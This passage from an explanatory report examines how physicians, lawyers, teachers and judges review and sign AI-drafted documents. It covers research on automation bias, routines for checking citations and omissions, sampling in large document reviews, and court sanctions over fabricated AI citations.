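Reviewers may also become worse at finding errors if they stop doing the work themselves. The most direct evidence is a clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite. Three months after clinicians began using AI to help detect tumors, their ability to detect tumors without it had dropped by about 6%. The study is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes during those months could have caused the drop. Detecting tumors is also a visual skill, and the ability to write a treatment plan or a legal argument may decline more slowly or not at all.

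Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of 666 people in which heavy users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about critical thinking. This is weaker evidence, because the participants rated themselves, and because people who dislike analytical work may use AI more.

An experiment at the University of Minnesota suggests otherwise. Four professors had about 100 upper-level law students synthesize legal sources, apply them to a client's problem and revise a memo, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The blog Midwest Frontier AI reports that one group used AI from the start and the other only for the final edit. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early performed better later, even after they lost access to it.

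The two results are compatible. Help with the sources may have left the students with a better understanding of that client's problem when they later worked alone. The experiment did not follow them through months of practice, so it cannot show whether a lawyer who uses AI to draft every brief for two years would still notice a missing argument. The risk is probably greatest for people who never learned to do the task unaided, such as a new teacher who has only ever edited AI-written goals.

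### Evidence that reviewers do better

Many studies of AI help with data analysis report automation bias, but others find little or none, according to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025). The studies also disagree about whether experts working in their own field show the bias. Experts do have an advantage, because they can often reach a decision from the raw data without relying on the AI's explanation.

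But Biro's physicians were experts doing a familiar task. They could have judged the patient's message before reading the draft. Many apparently did not, or let the draft change their minds. Experts can still miss errors because a finished reply makes it easy not to use their expertise.

Real clinical notes provide stronger contrary evidence. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition tends to produce garbled or wrong words, which look out of place. A language model's errors usually fit the sentence around them, so physicians may catch fewer of them.

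Clinicians also leave many drafted replies to patients unused. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all the drafts they used needed editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so the low figure does not show that professionals read the other drafts and rejected them. It also does not measure errors in the drafts they did send.

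Hazra and colleagues cite an experiment with German theses in which evaluators preferred texts labeled as human-written to identical texts labeled as AI-generated. In their own experiment, however, telling editors that an abstract came from AI had little effect on how much they changed it. Disclosure closed the gap in editing between AI and human abstracts mainly because editors made fewer changes to human-written abstracts once they knew a person had written them. A label may make readers think less of a text without making them check it, and signers who use an AI scribe or an IEP generator already know where the draft came from.

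General skepticism about AI seems more useful than a label. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers with a less favorable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign workers to be skeptical, so skepticism may not have caused the better results.

### Whether accountability reduces the bias

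The participants in these experiments risked little, while a physician or lawyer who signs a bad document can lose a license. If that threat makes people more careful, the problem is smaller in practice than the experiments suggest. Bengio and colleagues write that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and they list greater accountability among the remedies researchers have proposed for older kinds of automation.

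Two experiments on cockpit automation, both much older than language models, varied accountability. In one, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

The result with professionals was less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible.

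Physicians, lawyers and teachers are more like the pilots than the students, because they already know they answer for their work. Reminding them again may add little. Neither experiment involved reviewing a written draft, so even this comparison is uncertain.

Beck and colleagues offered half the workers in their experiment a bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%, and these workers did no better than the rest. The bonus was only £0.75, and nobody had to explain a wrong answer, so the experiment is a weak test of what a threat to someone's career would do. But the result fits the low catch rate for errors that required understanding the rules, because people cannot correct a mistake they don't recognize, however much they want to.

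There is also evidence from court filings, where people have more at stake. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number grew each year despite predictions that sanctions would deter careless filers. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that the incidents in one tracker involved 509 attorneys and 16 judges by April 2026.

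These counts show that the threat of punishment does not stop every careless filing, but it may still reduce their number. The number of AI-drafted filings was also growing, and the counts leave out false citations that lawyers caught before filing. Damien Charlotin told Scientific American that new decisions in his database had leveled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter. If lawyers' use of AI kept rising during that time, the share of AI-drafted filings with false citations may have fallen.

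The risk of losing a license probably matters most when professionals expect someone to look for their errors soon. Lawyers can expect their opponents to do so, but a physician may never learn that a note left out a symptom. An insurer's physician with an hourly quota is held to that quota every day, but has to answer for accuracy only when a patient appeals.

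## How to check a draft before signing it

Warnings and penalties don't reliably make people catch errors, so signers need a routine that works even when they are tired. In this routine, the signer records a judgment before seeing the draft. The signer then has the tool link each claim to its source, opens every source, checks for omissions against a list made from the case file, corrects the draft and signs it.

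### Deciding before reading the draft

Professionals can write down their own judgment before opening the software's draft. An insurer's physician can read the patient's file and write down "approve" or "deny" with a reason. A teacher can list the student's needs that most deserve a goal, and a lawyer can note the main arguments and the cases likely to hurt the client. The quicker alternative is to read the draft first and ask whether it seems right.

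Trials give this step only modest support. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 U.S. physicians diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other wrote down its own answers, then read the AI's analysis and a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed. Physicians who decided first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterward. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%. The gap between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but the group that used the AI from the start also scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

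The trial does not show whether physicians catch more errors by deciding before or after they read the AI's analysis. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results and 90% according to its abstract, so physicians generally gained by following it. Deciding first should help most when the AI is wrong. It also leaves the physician with both answers on the page, so they can see what the AI changed and reconsider the change before accepting it. Among physicians who decided first, scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they read the AI's analysis.

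Deciding first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half once the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. An insurer's physician with 40 denials a day would need roughly 40 to 60 extra minutes.

Professionals who write down their own answer before reading the AI's draft can still be swayed by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates from tissue images and then saw an AI's. Their final answers were about halfway between the two, whether or not the AI's estimate was better, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure.

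Psychologists call steps like this cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt quick acceptance. Another version asks people why the AI might be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), that question reduced overreliance more than showing the AI's explanation, but people tended to find the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of psychiatric patients' risk of violence in which three forcing methods all failed to reduce bias, most clearly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. A physician who has to type a reason for doubt 40 times a day may soon start pasting in the same sentence.

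Deciding before reading the draft therefore seems worth the time when the draft contains a judgment, such as a denial or a ruling. It adds less for a visit note, because the physician already made most of the judgments during the visit.

The signer should not enter their recorded judgment into the tool until the tool has produced its own analysis. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 configurations of eight language models difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, even though the researchers had told them to do their own analysis. GPT-4o, one of the older models, repeated most of the clinician's harmful suggestions, while the Gemini 3 Pro configurations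 lost almost no diagnostic accuracy. A judge who has an AI turn notes on a decision into an opinion should therefore not treat that opinion as independent support for the decision.

### Opening every source

A tool should link each claim in the draft to the passage that supports it, such as a moment in the recording, a line in a test report or a page of a court opinion. Many tools offer a written explanation instead. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the exact sentence usually meets that condition, but a link to a 60-page opinion may not. Links take the signer almost no time to use, though the vendor has to build them. The law students who reviewed debt cases did well with quoted passages in front of them, though the passages may not be the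 only reason.

In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron repeats a warning from Maura Grossman, a specialist in electronic evidence, that a citation shows that the tool looked at the right document, not that it interpreted the document correctly. The signer therefore has to open the source and read enough around the cited passage to understand it.

A false quotation does not look odd in fluent legal prose, so checking only the claims that look odd saves time but misses it. Questioning the chatbot about its draft is also no substitute for checking the claims. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people answered factual questions with a model's help. People who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right, though harder questions may have prompted the longer conversations.

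The Foo Law Lab proposes that IEP generators produce outlines instead of full drafts. A teacher who gets "reading: long words, small group" has to decide what it means for Elena before writing a goal. But the teacher also has to write the sentences, which is much of the work AI was supposed to save.

The lab did not test its proposal, and related research is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites one study in which breaking an analysis into editable steps and assumptions helped people verify it. In another, people who saw part of an AI's solution relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but seeing the complete solution worked better still. An outline that leaves out the tool's reasons could make errors harder to find. The best version for an IEP would probably be a list of short points, each linked to the child's data, for the teacher to turn into prose.

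### Omissions, corrections and the signature

The signer needs a list drawn from the case file to catch facts the draft leaves out, because opening every source the draft cites won't reveal them. A physician can note the patient's complaints and medication changes during the visit, and an IEP team can list each concern the parents raised. A lawyer can list the arguments in the other side's brief and search separately for rulings that weaken the client's position.

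A list for a simple visit might take two minutes to make, while one for a year of school records could take an hour. Rereading the draft more slowly instead takes about as long and gives the reviewer nothing to compare it with. The evidence for making a list is thin, and the students in the debt experiment still missed defects when they had a list of legal requirements. A list can help reviewers decide where to look, but they still have to understand what they find.

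Correcting works best as a separate pass. In the experiment on greenhouse gas figures, workers who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one let more errors through. A signer can avoid some of that pressure by marking every problem first and fixing them afterward, though this means going through the draft twice. Having the AI generate a new draft takes seconds, but the signer must then check all of it again because passages that were right before may have changed. A correction can also require changes elsewhere in the document. If a physician deletes a false aspirin allergy from a note, the treatment plan may still omit aspirin.

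Before signing, the signer reads the final version from start to finish and compares it with the judgment recorded at the beginning. If the two differ, the signer adds a sentence explaining the change, which takes a minute. Signing a batch of drafts at the end of the day is faster, but by then the physician has forgotten some of what the patients said. None of the trials described here tested this final check, so the case for it rests on common sense.

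### Why checking some of the citations is not enough

If, to use made-up numbers, an AI drafts a brief with 40 citations and each has an independent 3% chance of being false, the chance that all 40 are sound is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%. The brief therefore has about a 70% chance of containing at least one false citation.

Suppose the lawyer reads the draft carefully and catches 60% of false citations. Each citation then has a 1.2% chance of being false and missed. In a brief with 40 citations, the chance that at least one false citation remains is about 38%.

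If exactly two of the 40 citations are false and the lawyer opens ten sources at random, the first false citation has a 30 in 40 chance of being among the unopened ones, and the second then has a 29 in 39 chance. Multiplying these gives a 56% chance that the lawyer misses both and finds nothing wrong. Even opening 30 of the 40 would leave at least one false citation unopened 44% of the time, although a lawyer who found the other one should then check the rest.

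Real errors are not fully independent, since one bad search can produce several false citations at once. This clustering lowers the chance that a brief contains any errors, but a brief that contains one is more likely to contain others.

Opening all 40 sources takes two hours at three minutes each. Opening only ten saves an hour and a half, but it does not justify a signature that vouches for the whole brief. A single signed document needs a full check because a low average error rate does not help the client whose brief cites a false case or the patient whose note lists the wrong allergy.

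### Large document reviews

Lawyers also sign for work that nobody could check in full. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the parties exchange evidence, one side may have to search millions of emails for those that match the other side's requests. Sampling is the accepted way to test these searches.

A lawyer's signature on a discovery response certifies something different from a signature on a brief. Under part (g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, the lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome. Lawyers certify that a document is "complete and correct" only for the disclosures each side owes without a request, so a lawyer who hands over 50,000 emails in response to a request does not certify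 that the search found every responsive one. But the judge must impose a sanction if the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, explain how lawyers measure such a search. Three of the five authors work at Relativity, which sells review software. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found, so a review that found 8,000 of 10,000 has 80% recall. Precision is the share of the selected documents that are responsive. Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that were responsive. Lawyers need these measurements because their impressions can be badly wrong. In a 1985 study, experienced lawyers using keyword searches believed they were finding at least 75% of the responsive documents when they were finding about 20%.

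A lawyer estimates elusion by reading a random sample of the discarded documents. Suppose a review selects 6,000 documents and discards 494,000, and the lawyer finds nothing responsive in a sample of 300 discards. If 1% of the discards were responsive, a sample of 300 would miss them all only 4.9% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). The lawyer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, a limit that can also be estimated by dividing three by the sample size.

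That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because 1% of 494,000 is 4,940 documents. If the review missed that many, its recall was only about 55%, even if every document it selected was responsive. Lawyers can narrow the range of plausible recall with larger samples, but it stays wide when few documents are responsive. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a sample of 1,500 discarded documents produces an estimated recall of 67%, with a plausible range of 41% to 83%.

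Sampling only what the software discarded also misses the mistakes of human reviewers. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, that test showed 100% recall for a review in which software ranked the documents and contract lawyers read them. An expert who blindly reviewed a random sample from the whole collection put recall at 64%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* explains that the contract lawyers had wrongly rejected responsive documents, which were not in the pile the test sampled. Its writer advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but judges have shared the concern. In April 2025, the judge in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation required a defendant to sample the full set of documents.

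### Language models as document reviewers

The Redgrave study also tested Relativity's aiR, which uses a language model to classify each document, on the same 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. aiR found 88% of the documents the expert considered responsive, while the contract lawyers' review found 64%. aiR's precision was lower, with 29% of its selections responsive, compared with 39% for the lawyers' review. Relativity reports that elusion, the share of discarded documents that were responsive, was 1% for aiR and 3% for the older workflow, a small difference despite the 24-point gap in recall.

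Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed the data and found the two methods comparable. The older software's recall figure counted only documents that the contract lawyers had also approved, while aiR's figure was unfiltered. With the same human filter, aiR's recall falls to 59.5%. Without it, the older software's recall rises to 97.2%, but only by counting all 34,409 documents it sent to the reviewers, about three-quarters of the collection. Their paper also makes a stronger comparison, using another older method that they helped develop. That method learned from 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions and roughly matched aiR.

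The expert's judgments are also uncertain. He marked only 73 documents in his sample of 1,000 as responsive. After seeing the AI's reasoning, he changed his mind about ten he had rejected and moved six more to borderline. Cameron points out that nobody showed the expert the AI's reasons for doubting documents he had accepted, and that no second expert judged whether the reasoning was right or merely persuasive. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers classify each sampled document before seeing the AI's answer, then look at the disagreements and log every change.

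Keeling, Mangum and colleagues found better precision in another 2026 case study, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*. They compared aiR with human coding on 1,600 documents from a real matter, and aiR achieved 89% recall and 85% precision. Its results were more mixed when sorting documents by legal issue.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), LinkedIn used aiR to make the final decisions on which documents were responsive, while people checked samples from each category. Peck (2026), who as a judge approved an earlier generation of review software in 2012, calls it the first federal decision to accept generative AI for that purpose. The plaintiffs did not challenge that use, but they asked for error rates and elusion estimates. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that the judge refused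 because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced.

A party that cannot see the test results will struggle to show that the search failed. In *Old Rules, New Tools*, Davies, Wenzel and Guruli (2026) advise that parties who want these figures write the requirement into their agreement on electronic evidence before discovery begins.

### Automated checkers and a second AI

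A citation checker looks up each case in a database, and some products also compare quotations with the text of the opinion. That comparison should have exposed the invented quotations in the *Fletcher* brief. It would not have caught the brief's false description of *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, because the case is real. A checker that works through a brief's citations also can't flag a controlling decision the brief never mentions. A lookup takes seconds, so a lawyer should run one before opening the sources, to avoid spending time on cases that don't exist.

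A second language model can do more, such as comparing a brief's description of a case with the opinion. But it may accept false statements that it should be checking. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in software, with notes from another program. False notes that a safeguard was present reduced the share of real flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a safeguard was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, often because the models looked for the safeguard and found it.

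Telling the models to be skeptical did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate request, then showing the model which notes had failed, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained half as much, which could be chance. In a small early test, a checklist made things worse because the model called code safe more often after working through it.

The results come from software code, but they suggest a sensible way to use a second AI on a brief. The lawyer should give it the draft and the opinions, leave out any statement that someone has verified the citations, and have it check each claim separately.

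A second AI may make the same mistakes as the first. Both models have probably learned from similar text, and they may search the same database or work from the same faulty transcript. If a recording did not pick up the patient's answer about allergies, no model can recover it from the transcript. Repeating the question removes errors that vary from run to run but leaves the consistent ones. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%, but suggestions that could cause moderate harm fell only from 54.6% to 23.0%.

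In the example of the 40 citations, a second AI that missed a random 20% of false citations would cut the chance of a false citation in the brief from 70% to 21%. If it shared the drafting AI's weaknesses and missed 80% of them, the chance would still be 62%. A lawyer rarely knows which figure is closer. A model from another company, working from sources the lawyer downloaded separately, is less likely to repeat the first one's errors, but the lawyer still has to open the sources.

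### Time saved and time spent

AI saves the most time in document review. In the Redgrave study, one lawyer spent 18 hours on the AI workflow, while a team of 24 people spent 1,123 hours on the older one. Checking the AI's result can take longer than producing it. The team averaged between one and a half and two minutes per document, so reading a validation sample of 1,000 documents at that pace would take 25 to 33 hours. That would bring the total for the AI workflow to between 43 and 51 hours, still far below 1,123.

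The balance is closer for single documents. In the debt experiment, students with AI finished about a quarter faster, even while checking its answers. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 to plan patients' care scored higher but took longer. In one simulation, clinicians needed 4.5 minutes to edit a visit note, which saves time only if writing the note would have taken longer. The Dutch cardiologists still cut their documentation time by about 30%. None of these figures covers a lawyer who opens every source in an AI-drafted brief.

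Professionals would have to do some of this checking even without AI. A lawyer writing a brief unaided has to read the cases, and a teacher has to look at the test results before choosing a goal. AI can save them time on searching and wording, but the lawyer still needs the two hours to read the 40 opinions. A firm that expects AI to save those hours too is expecting its lawyers to sign briefs without reading the cases.

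## When the AI draft comes from someone else

Signers do not always know that AI wrote the text they sign. A speech therapist emails a paragraph about a child's present levels, and the special education teacher pastes it into the IEP. An attending physician signs a resident's note without knowing that the resident let an AI scribe write it. Lawyers receive drafts from paralegals, other firms and sometimes clients, and judges receive proposed orders from the parties.

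The origin of a draft matters because people and language models make different mistakes. A junior lawyer may overstate what a case supports, but will rarely make up a quotation and a page number for it, as a language model may. A supervisor used to reviewing human work may therefore check the argument and trust the quotations.

### The duty to supervise

Two of the American Bar Association's model rules cover supervision. Under Rule 5.1, partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to set up measures that keep the firm's lawyers within the professional rules, and a lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to see that the other complies. Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties for paralegals, other staff and outside services. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 applies both rules to AI, so managers must have a clear policy on its use and train people to follow it.

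Supervisors are not automatically responsible for a subordinate's violation, but they are responsible if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing.

A signature creates a stricter duty. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, a federal judge in Philadelphia explains that a lawyer's certification under Rule 11 is the same whether or not associates, clerks or other staff helped with the draft (Kearney, 2026). The lawyer who signs a brief must have checked it, while a partner who did not sign it can point to good training and a sensible policy.

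Medicine has no single equivalent of these rules. Since 2020, Medicare has let physicians "review and verify" notes by residents, nurses and students instead of writing their own. A teaching physician who bills for a resident's work must generally have been present for the key part of the visit, and so has some memory to check the note against. State laws on supervising physician assistants vary widely, and some require the physician to review a share of the charts. These rules rest on the assumption that whoever wrote the note was thinking about the patient while writing it. If a resident and then the attending physician skim and sign an AI-drafted note, perhaps neither has checked it.

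In special education, the duty falls mainly on the school district. Federal rules let paraprofessionals help with special education only if they are appropriately trained and supervised. The district's representative on the IEP team must also be qualified to provide specially designed instruction or to supervise it. No federal rule requires a special education director to read every plan. But parents bring their complaints against the district, so a director has good reason to find out which staff members and contractors use AI.

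### Six hours of editing in *Farris*

John Farris pleaded guilty to drug crimes in Kentucky and appealed an increase in his sentence for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload documents from the case to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI product, to create a first draft of the brief. Howe then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file. He prepared the reply brief the same way.

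In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit judges first became suspicious of a brief because its file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results." They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, which were real, or in any other authority the judges could find. The brief also said that the court had reversed a similar increase in an earlier case, *Washington*, when the court had upheld the increase. It quoted the court as finding no evidence in another case, *Anthony*, that the defendant had supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded being a supervisor.

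The judges ordered Howe to send them a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs and how he had checked them. He admitted the errors and accepted responsibility. He also said he was unfamiliar with the program and that nobody had disciplined him in 40 years of practice. The court removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred the matter to its chief judge to consider discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

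Citing Rule 5.3, the court held that Howe fell short of his duties by relying on staff to supervise the AI's work instead of doing it himself or having another lawyer do it. The lack of a lawyer's supervision was only part of the problem. By Howe's account, the staff member uploaded documents and he did the editing, so a lawyer did work on the draft. But he spent those hours adding to the text and never compared it with the cases. Spending ten minutes reading the *Washington* opinion would have helped Farris more than another hour of editing. Some of the physicians in Biro's experiment also edited a faulty message and left the error in.

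### An assistant's hidden use of AI

Unlike Howe, the New York lawyer in *Lifetime Well* says she did not know that AI had helped write her draft. She had three business days to file a motion to dismiss, and she assigned a recent law school graduate to help and to "double confirm" all the citations. The graduate used two AI research tools from LexisNexis without telling her. The motion contained at least eight faulty citations, including some to real cases that did not support the argument or did not contain the quoted words.

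She argued that she had acted reasonably by asking for a second check and being assured that it had happened. Kearney disagreed, because a lawyer who signs a brief has a duty to know what is in it. The second check was also poorly designed, since she asked the person who had found the citations to confirm them.

She then missed a chance to correct the motion. On the day the other side pointed out a false quotation, her firm caught the same graduate using AI in two other cases. Nobody connected the two discoveries, and a week later she filed a reply brief without rechecking the motion. After the judge demanded an explanation, the graduate gave her a spreadsheet explaining each citation. The firm ran it through AI detectors, which classified it as entirely AI-generated. Reading the cases would have been more useful, because a detector cannot show whether a case supports an argument.

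The firm fired the graduate. Kearney ordered the lawyer to pay a $4,000 fine to a legal charity with her own money, and criticized the firing as "a misallocation of responsibility." The firm had some reason to fire the graduate if the graduate had falsely claimed to have checked the citations. But firing people also teaches other staff to hide their use of AI, which leaves supervisors with even less idea of what to check.

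### Local counsel who lend their names

A lawyer from another state can usually appear in a federal court for a single case by working with local counsel, a lawyer who belongs to that court's bar. The visiting lawyer often does nearly all the writing. The local lawyer knows the court's rules and vouches for the visitor.

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, Mr. Brigandi represented the plaintiffs for free because his son was dating the daughter of Ms. Couvrette, one of the plaintiffs. A local lawyer, Mr. Murphy, sponsored him. Brigandi's summary judgment papers cited cases that did not exist and quoted words that no court had written.

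One of the clients may have helped generate the false citations with an AI tool, according to *Parade of Horribles* (2026) on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar Association's blog. The judge struck the briefs, fined Brigandi and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims with prejudice, so they cannot bring those claims again. The dismissal rested partly on evidence that a client had taken part. That makes it less harsh than it first appears, since a client who writes false citations is in a different position from one who merely hired a careless lawyer. The client's possible role also means that lawyers have to check text from clients as carefully as text from staff.

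The judge also ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to pay the other side $94,704.38 for the cost of dealing with the briefs. Brigandi had to pay 85% and Murphy 15%, or $14,205.66. *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of the judge's reasoning on Murphy's share.

The court's local rule requires local counsel to "meaningfully participate" in the case. Murphy argued that the phrase was vague, that he had no part in the summary judgment papers, and that nobody had told him to act as a check on Brigandi's work. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke replied that he had specifically told Murphy, after an earlier mistake by Brigandi, to help ensure that the filings followed the rules. Murphy also admitted having "serious concerns" about both Brigandi and Couvrette. He had decided to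 withdraw once the parties finished filing their main briefs, and he reviewed nothing in the meantime. Clarke therefore found Murphy's failure willful.

Clarke wrote that meaningful participation ordinarily does not require local counsel to check every citation. But if Murphy had looked at the motion, he would have seen that it gave a false word count and that its exhibits broke the court's filing rules. Those problems would have given him good reason to look up a few of the cases.

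Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in a Delaware case found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules by filing a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, who was local counsel, had said he received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

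The two local lawyers probably fared differently because of what they knew and how they responded. Murphy had a warning from the judge, his own doubts about his colleague and time to act, and he denied that checking was his job. The Delaware lawyer had little time and did not dispute his responsibility. He still broke the rules, and receiving a draft late is a poor excuse, since a lawyer without time to read a brief can ask for an extension or refuse to sign. If judges gave much weight to that excuse, local counsel would have a reason to prefer late drafts.

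*Lifetime Well* supports this explanation. Jeffrey Goldin, the Philadelphia lawyer who served as local counsel, signed the motion without reading the cases, and Kearney wrote that local counsel "is not a rubber stamp." But because Goldin accepted responsibility, took a course on AI and changed how he worked, the judge ordered him only to send the ruling and his new AI policy to a local lawyers' association. In another case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who had signed filings with fabricated authorities had violated Rule 11, but it released one of them from further sanctions.

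Disclosing an error promptly can matter even more than a lawyer's role. In August 2026, in the same Delaware federal court, Choe-Groves declined to sanction a lawyer who had missed a faulty one-page section of his own AI draft (*Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*). The lawyer had told the other side and the court about it soon after he found it.

### Drafts from a judge's own staff

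Judges depend on drafts from law clerks and interns. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after AI errors from their chambers reached the public record. They explained what happened in letters that Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, released that October.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a securities case against CorMedix, a drug company. The company's lawyers then wrote to tell him that his opinion contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. An intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, violating a chambers policy that Neals had communicated only orally.

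In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it. When the state asked what had gone wrong, Wingate at first referred only to clerical errors and replaced the order. He gave a fuller account three months later, after Senator Grassley asked for one.

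Both judges said the drafts had gone out before their usual review. That explains how the errors got past their staff, but a ruling has no legal force until a judge issues it, and each of these went out under a judge's name. The parties had to find the mistakes themselves and criticize a judge who would decide the rest of their case, so a less confident lawyer might have kept quiet.

### The prosecutor's order in *Payne*

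Judges also sign orders that one side's lawyer has written. Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence for the 2019 killing of Kenneth Herring, whom she chased and shot after seeing him hit another vehicle. She asked the trial court in Clayton County, Georgia, for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to write the state's briefs against the request and a proposed order denying it. In September 2025 the judge, Jewel Scott, denied the request in an order that Leslie had largely prepared.

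*Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion of May 5, recounts that the justices found nine citations in the order that either did not exist or did not support the point. At oral argument, Leslie said she did not believe the citations had been in her version and suggested that the order had changed after she prepared it. *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that Scott had issued the order as drafted, including the false citations. Leslie later admitted that she had not verified the AI's output. She identified twelve more bad citations in her trial court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the justices.

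Payne's lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, told the justices that he had not noticed the false citations either. The prosecutor, the judge and the defense each had a chance to catch them, but the justices found them only on appeal.

The court suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of legal education. It vacated Scott's order and told her to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. It did not decide whether Payne deserves a new trial. Fleischman said his client would spend more time in prison waiting for an answer because of the state's mistake.

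The majority admonished the district attorney's office as well as Leslie. Justice LaGrua, joined by Justice Colvin, dissented in part, objecting to what she saw as a rebuke of the elected district attorney, Tasha Mosley. LaGrua accepted that Mosley's name was on the briefs and that she was ultimately responsible for her staff. But LaGrua argued that Mosley had to be able to trust her lawyers, who each take an oath, and noted that Mosley had apologized, disciplined Leslie severely and promised new policies. The majority answered that it had admonished the office, because Leslie had filed the papers on its behalf, and not Mosley personally.

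LaGrua is right that a chief prosecutor cannot recheck every brief. Rule 5.1 does not require that, but it does require managers to have reasonable measures in place beforehand. Mosley's letter said the office would expand its internet and social media policies "to specifically address the use of artificial intelligence," which suggests that they had not done so before. Her later response is a good reason for leniency, but it does not show that the office had prepared its lawyers. The majority could have made this point more clearly, since it criticized the office for unverified citations without examining how it supervised Leslie.

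### Whether judges should still sign proposed orders

Judges signed orders drafted by the winning side long before AI. The leading case is *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1985. Phyllis Anderson sued a North Carolina city for sex discrimination after it hired a man as its recreation director. The trial judge told the lawyers in a short memorandum that she had won and why. He asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings, gave the city a chance to respond, and then issued findings that differed considerably from the draft.

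An appeals court distrusted this procedure and reversed the judgment, but the Supreme Court restored it. The justices criticized judges who copy the winner's findings word for word and warned that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. Even so, they wrote that copied findings "are those of the court" and that an appeals court can overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.

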